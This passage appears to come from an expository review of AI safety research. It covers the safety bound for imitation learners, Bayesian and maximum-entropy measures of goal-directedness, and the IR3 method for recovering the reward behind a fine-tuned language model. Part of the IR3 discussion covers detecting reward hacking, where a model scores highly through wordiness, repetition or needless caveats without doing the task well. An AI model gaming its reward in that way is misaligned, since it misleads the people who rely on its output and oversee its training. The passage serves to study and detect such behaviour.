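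The basic argument for safety can be stated as a bound. If the probabilities of the imitator's possible runs differ from a person's by at most δ in total, no outcome can be more than δ more likely with the imitator than with the person. At a δ of 0.01, a million runs could include 10,000 that no person would have produced. The six arguments differ on whether those runs would be harmless mistakes or directed plans, and the bound doesn't determine which. δ can also grow when the imitator is used in situations unlike those in its training data.

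The bound applies to sampling actions from the imitator, not to always choosing its most probable action or to training a new agent on its log-probabilities. Cohen and Hutter consider reinforcement learners that plan over long periods a serious danger, and they don't extend their conclusion to such systems.

### Measuring how goal-directed behaviour is

In 2018 Laurent Orseau and colleagues tried to measure whether a system behaves as if it had a goal. They compared two kinds of description: a "device" description, which specifies what the system does for each input, and an "agent" description, which gives a function that the system optimises. They used Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each kind from the observed behaviour, and illustrated the method with an object moving on a small grid.

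A simplified calculation shows how this can favour a goal. Suppose a system makes one of two choices in each of ten states. A device that is equally likely to follow any rule has a 1 in 1,024 chance of making a particular set of ten choices. Now suppose an agent is equally likely to have any of ten goals, each of which leads to a different set of choices. It has a 1 in 10 chance of making the set that matches a particular goal. If the observed choices match one of the goals, and we initially considered a device and an agent equally likely, the probability that the system is an agent is about 99%. This result depends on which goals and rules the researcher considers possible. The calculation also compares only descriptions of behaviour, so it doesn't test the mechanism that produces the behaviour.

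Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness in 2024. It adapts the soft-optimal model from inverse reinforcement learning. Given a reward, one finds the temperature at which the model best predicts the system's actions, then measures how much better it predicts them than random guessing:

average, over the system's runs, of Σ [log(model's probability of the chosen action) − log(1 / number of actions)]

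In the worked problem, an expert who always waits and collects gets 2 log 2, or 1.39, for the true reward. The soft-optimal expert gets 0.33 because its choices are less predictable. A person who always waits and collects out of habit also gets 1.39, as does a stored table of scores. A reward of 1 for collecting and 0 for everything else gives 1.39 too.

The measure becomes more informative if we change the conditions so that waiting ends the run, and allow only positive temperatures, so that the model always prefers more reward. A system that switches to taking then scores log 2, or 0.69, for the true reward. A stored table that still waits scores 0, because even the best model predicts its behaviour no better than guessing. These scores are evidence about how well the reward predicts behaviour. If we also allowed negative temperatures, a system that minimised the reward would look just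 as goal-directed as one that maximised it.

### Reconstructing the reward behind a language model

The studies above rarely had a known reward to check a trained language model against. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, created one by training an already fine-tuned version of Llama-2-7B with reinforcement learning on one of five known reward models. They then tried to recover that reward using only the model's responses from before and after this training.

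Their method trains a separate network to pick out the later model's response from a set that also contains four responses by the earlier model. The best score for a response is then

log [P(response | prompt), later model ÷ P(response | prompt), earlier model] + a constant for the prompt

If reinforcement learning with a KL penalty reached its optimum, this formula recovers the training reward up to its scale and the constant, as with the writers' default probabilities in the previous section. But the formula gives a score for any two models, however they were produced, so the result is informative because of the comparison with the known reward.

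| Check | Range over the five reward models |
|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the known reward | 0.81 to 0.89 |
| Agreement on which of two responses is better | 83.8% to 87.8% |
| Overlap between the top tenth of responses under each reward | 88.9% to 93.2% |
| Win rate of a model retrained on the recovered reward, against the original | 45.8% to 49.2% |

According to the paper's introduction, the rank correlation was at least 0.89 in every case, but in the detailed results only one of the five cases reached that figure. In the last row, 50% would mean that GPT-4, which judged the responses, rated the two models equally good.

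The retrained models came close to the original in quality, but less close in how they wrote. In one comparison, training on the recovered reward raised the average known reward from 2.15 to 4.41, which is 94% of the way to the original model's 4.55. The KL divergence from the original fell only from 0.046 to 0.024, about half its starting value. Beigi and colleagues call such divergences small, but even the untrained starting model was close to the original by this measure.

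These results are good evidence of fit, and the retraining gives some evidence of prediction. Beigi and colleagues say they aim to find the objectives that a model has internalised, but their results don't test mechanism. The internal features they analysed came from the network they had trained to recover the reward, not from the language model. A language model that had learned to produce whatever usually accompanies a high reward could pass the same checks.

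The recovered reward can be useful even if that question remains open. Beigi and colleagues used its features to look for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high reward without doing the task well. For a reward that favoured long answers, they found 22 suspicious features, including wordiness, repetition and needless caveats. A score based on these features ranked a hacked response above an ordinary one 88% of the time, compared with 79% for a simple rule. The method needs roughly 100 to 500 known examples of hacking, so it is less suited to finding kinds that nobody has anticipated.

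Leading language models also go through reinforcement learning after they have learned to imitate text, and this can change their behaviour a great deal. In the comparison by Beigi and colleagues, the model before reinforcement learning won only 18.2% of the time against the model after it. A reward computed from the earlier model's log-probabilities describes the earlier model. Turner says he has not analysed reinforcement learning that starts from a pre-trained language model, and Cohen and Hutter's argument covers only imitation. Researchers therefore have to test the final model to learn its objective.
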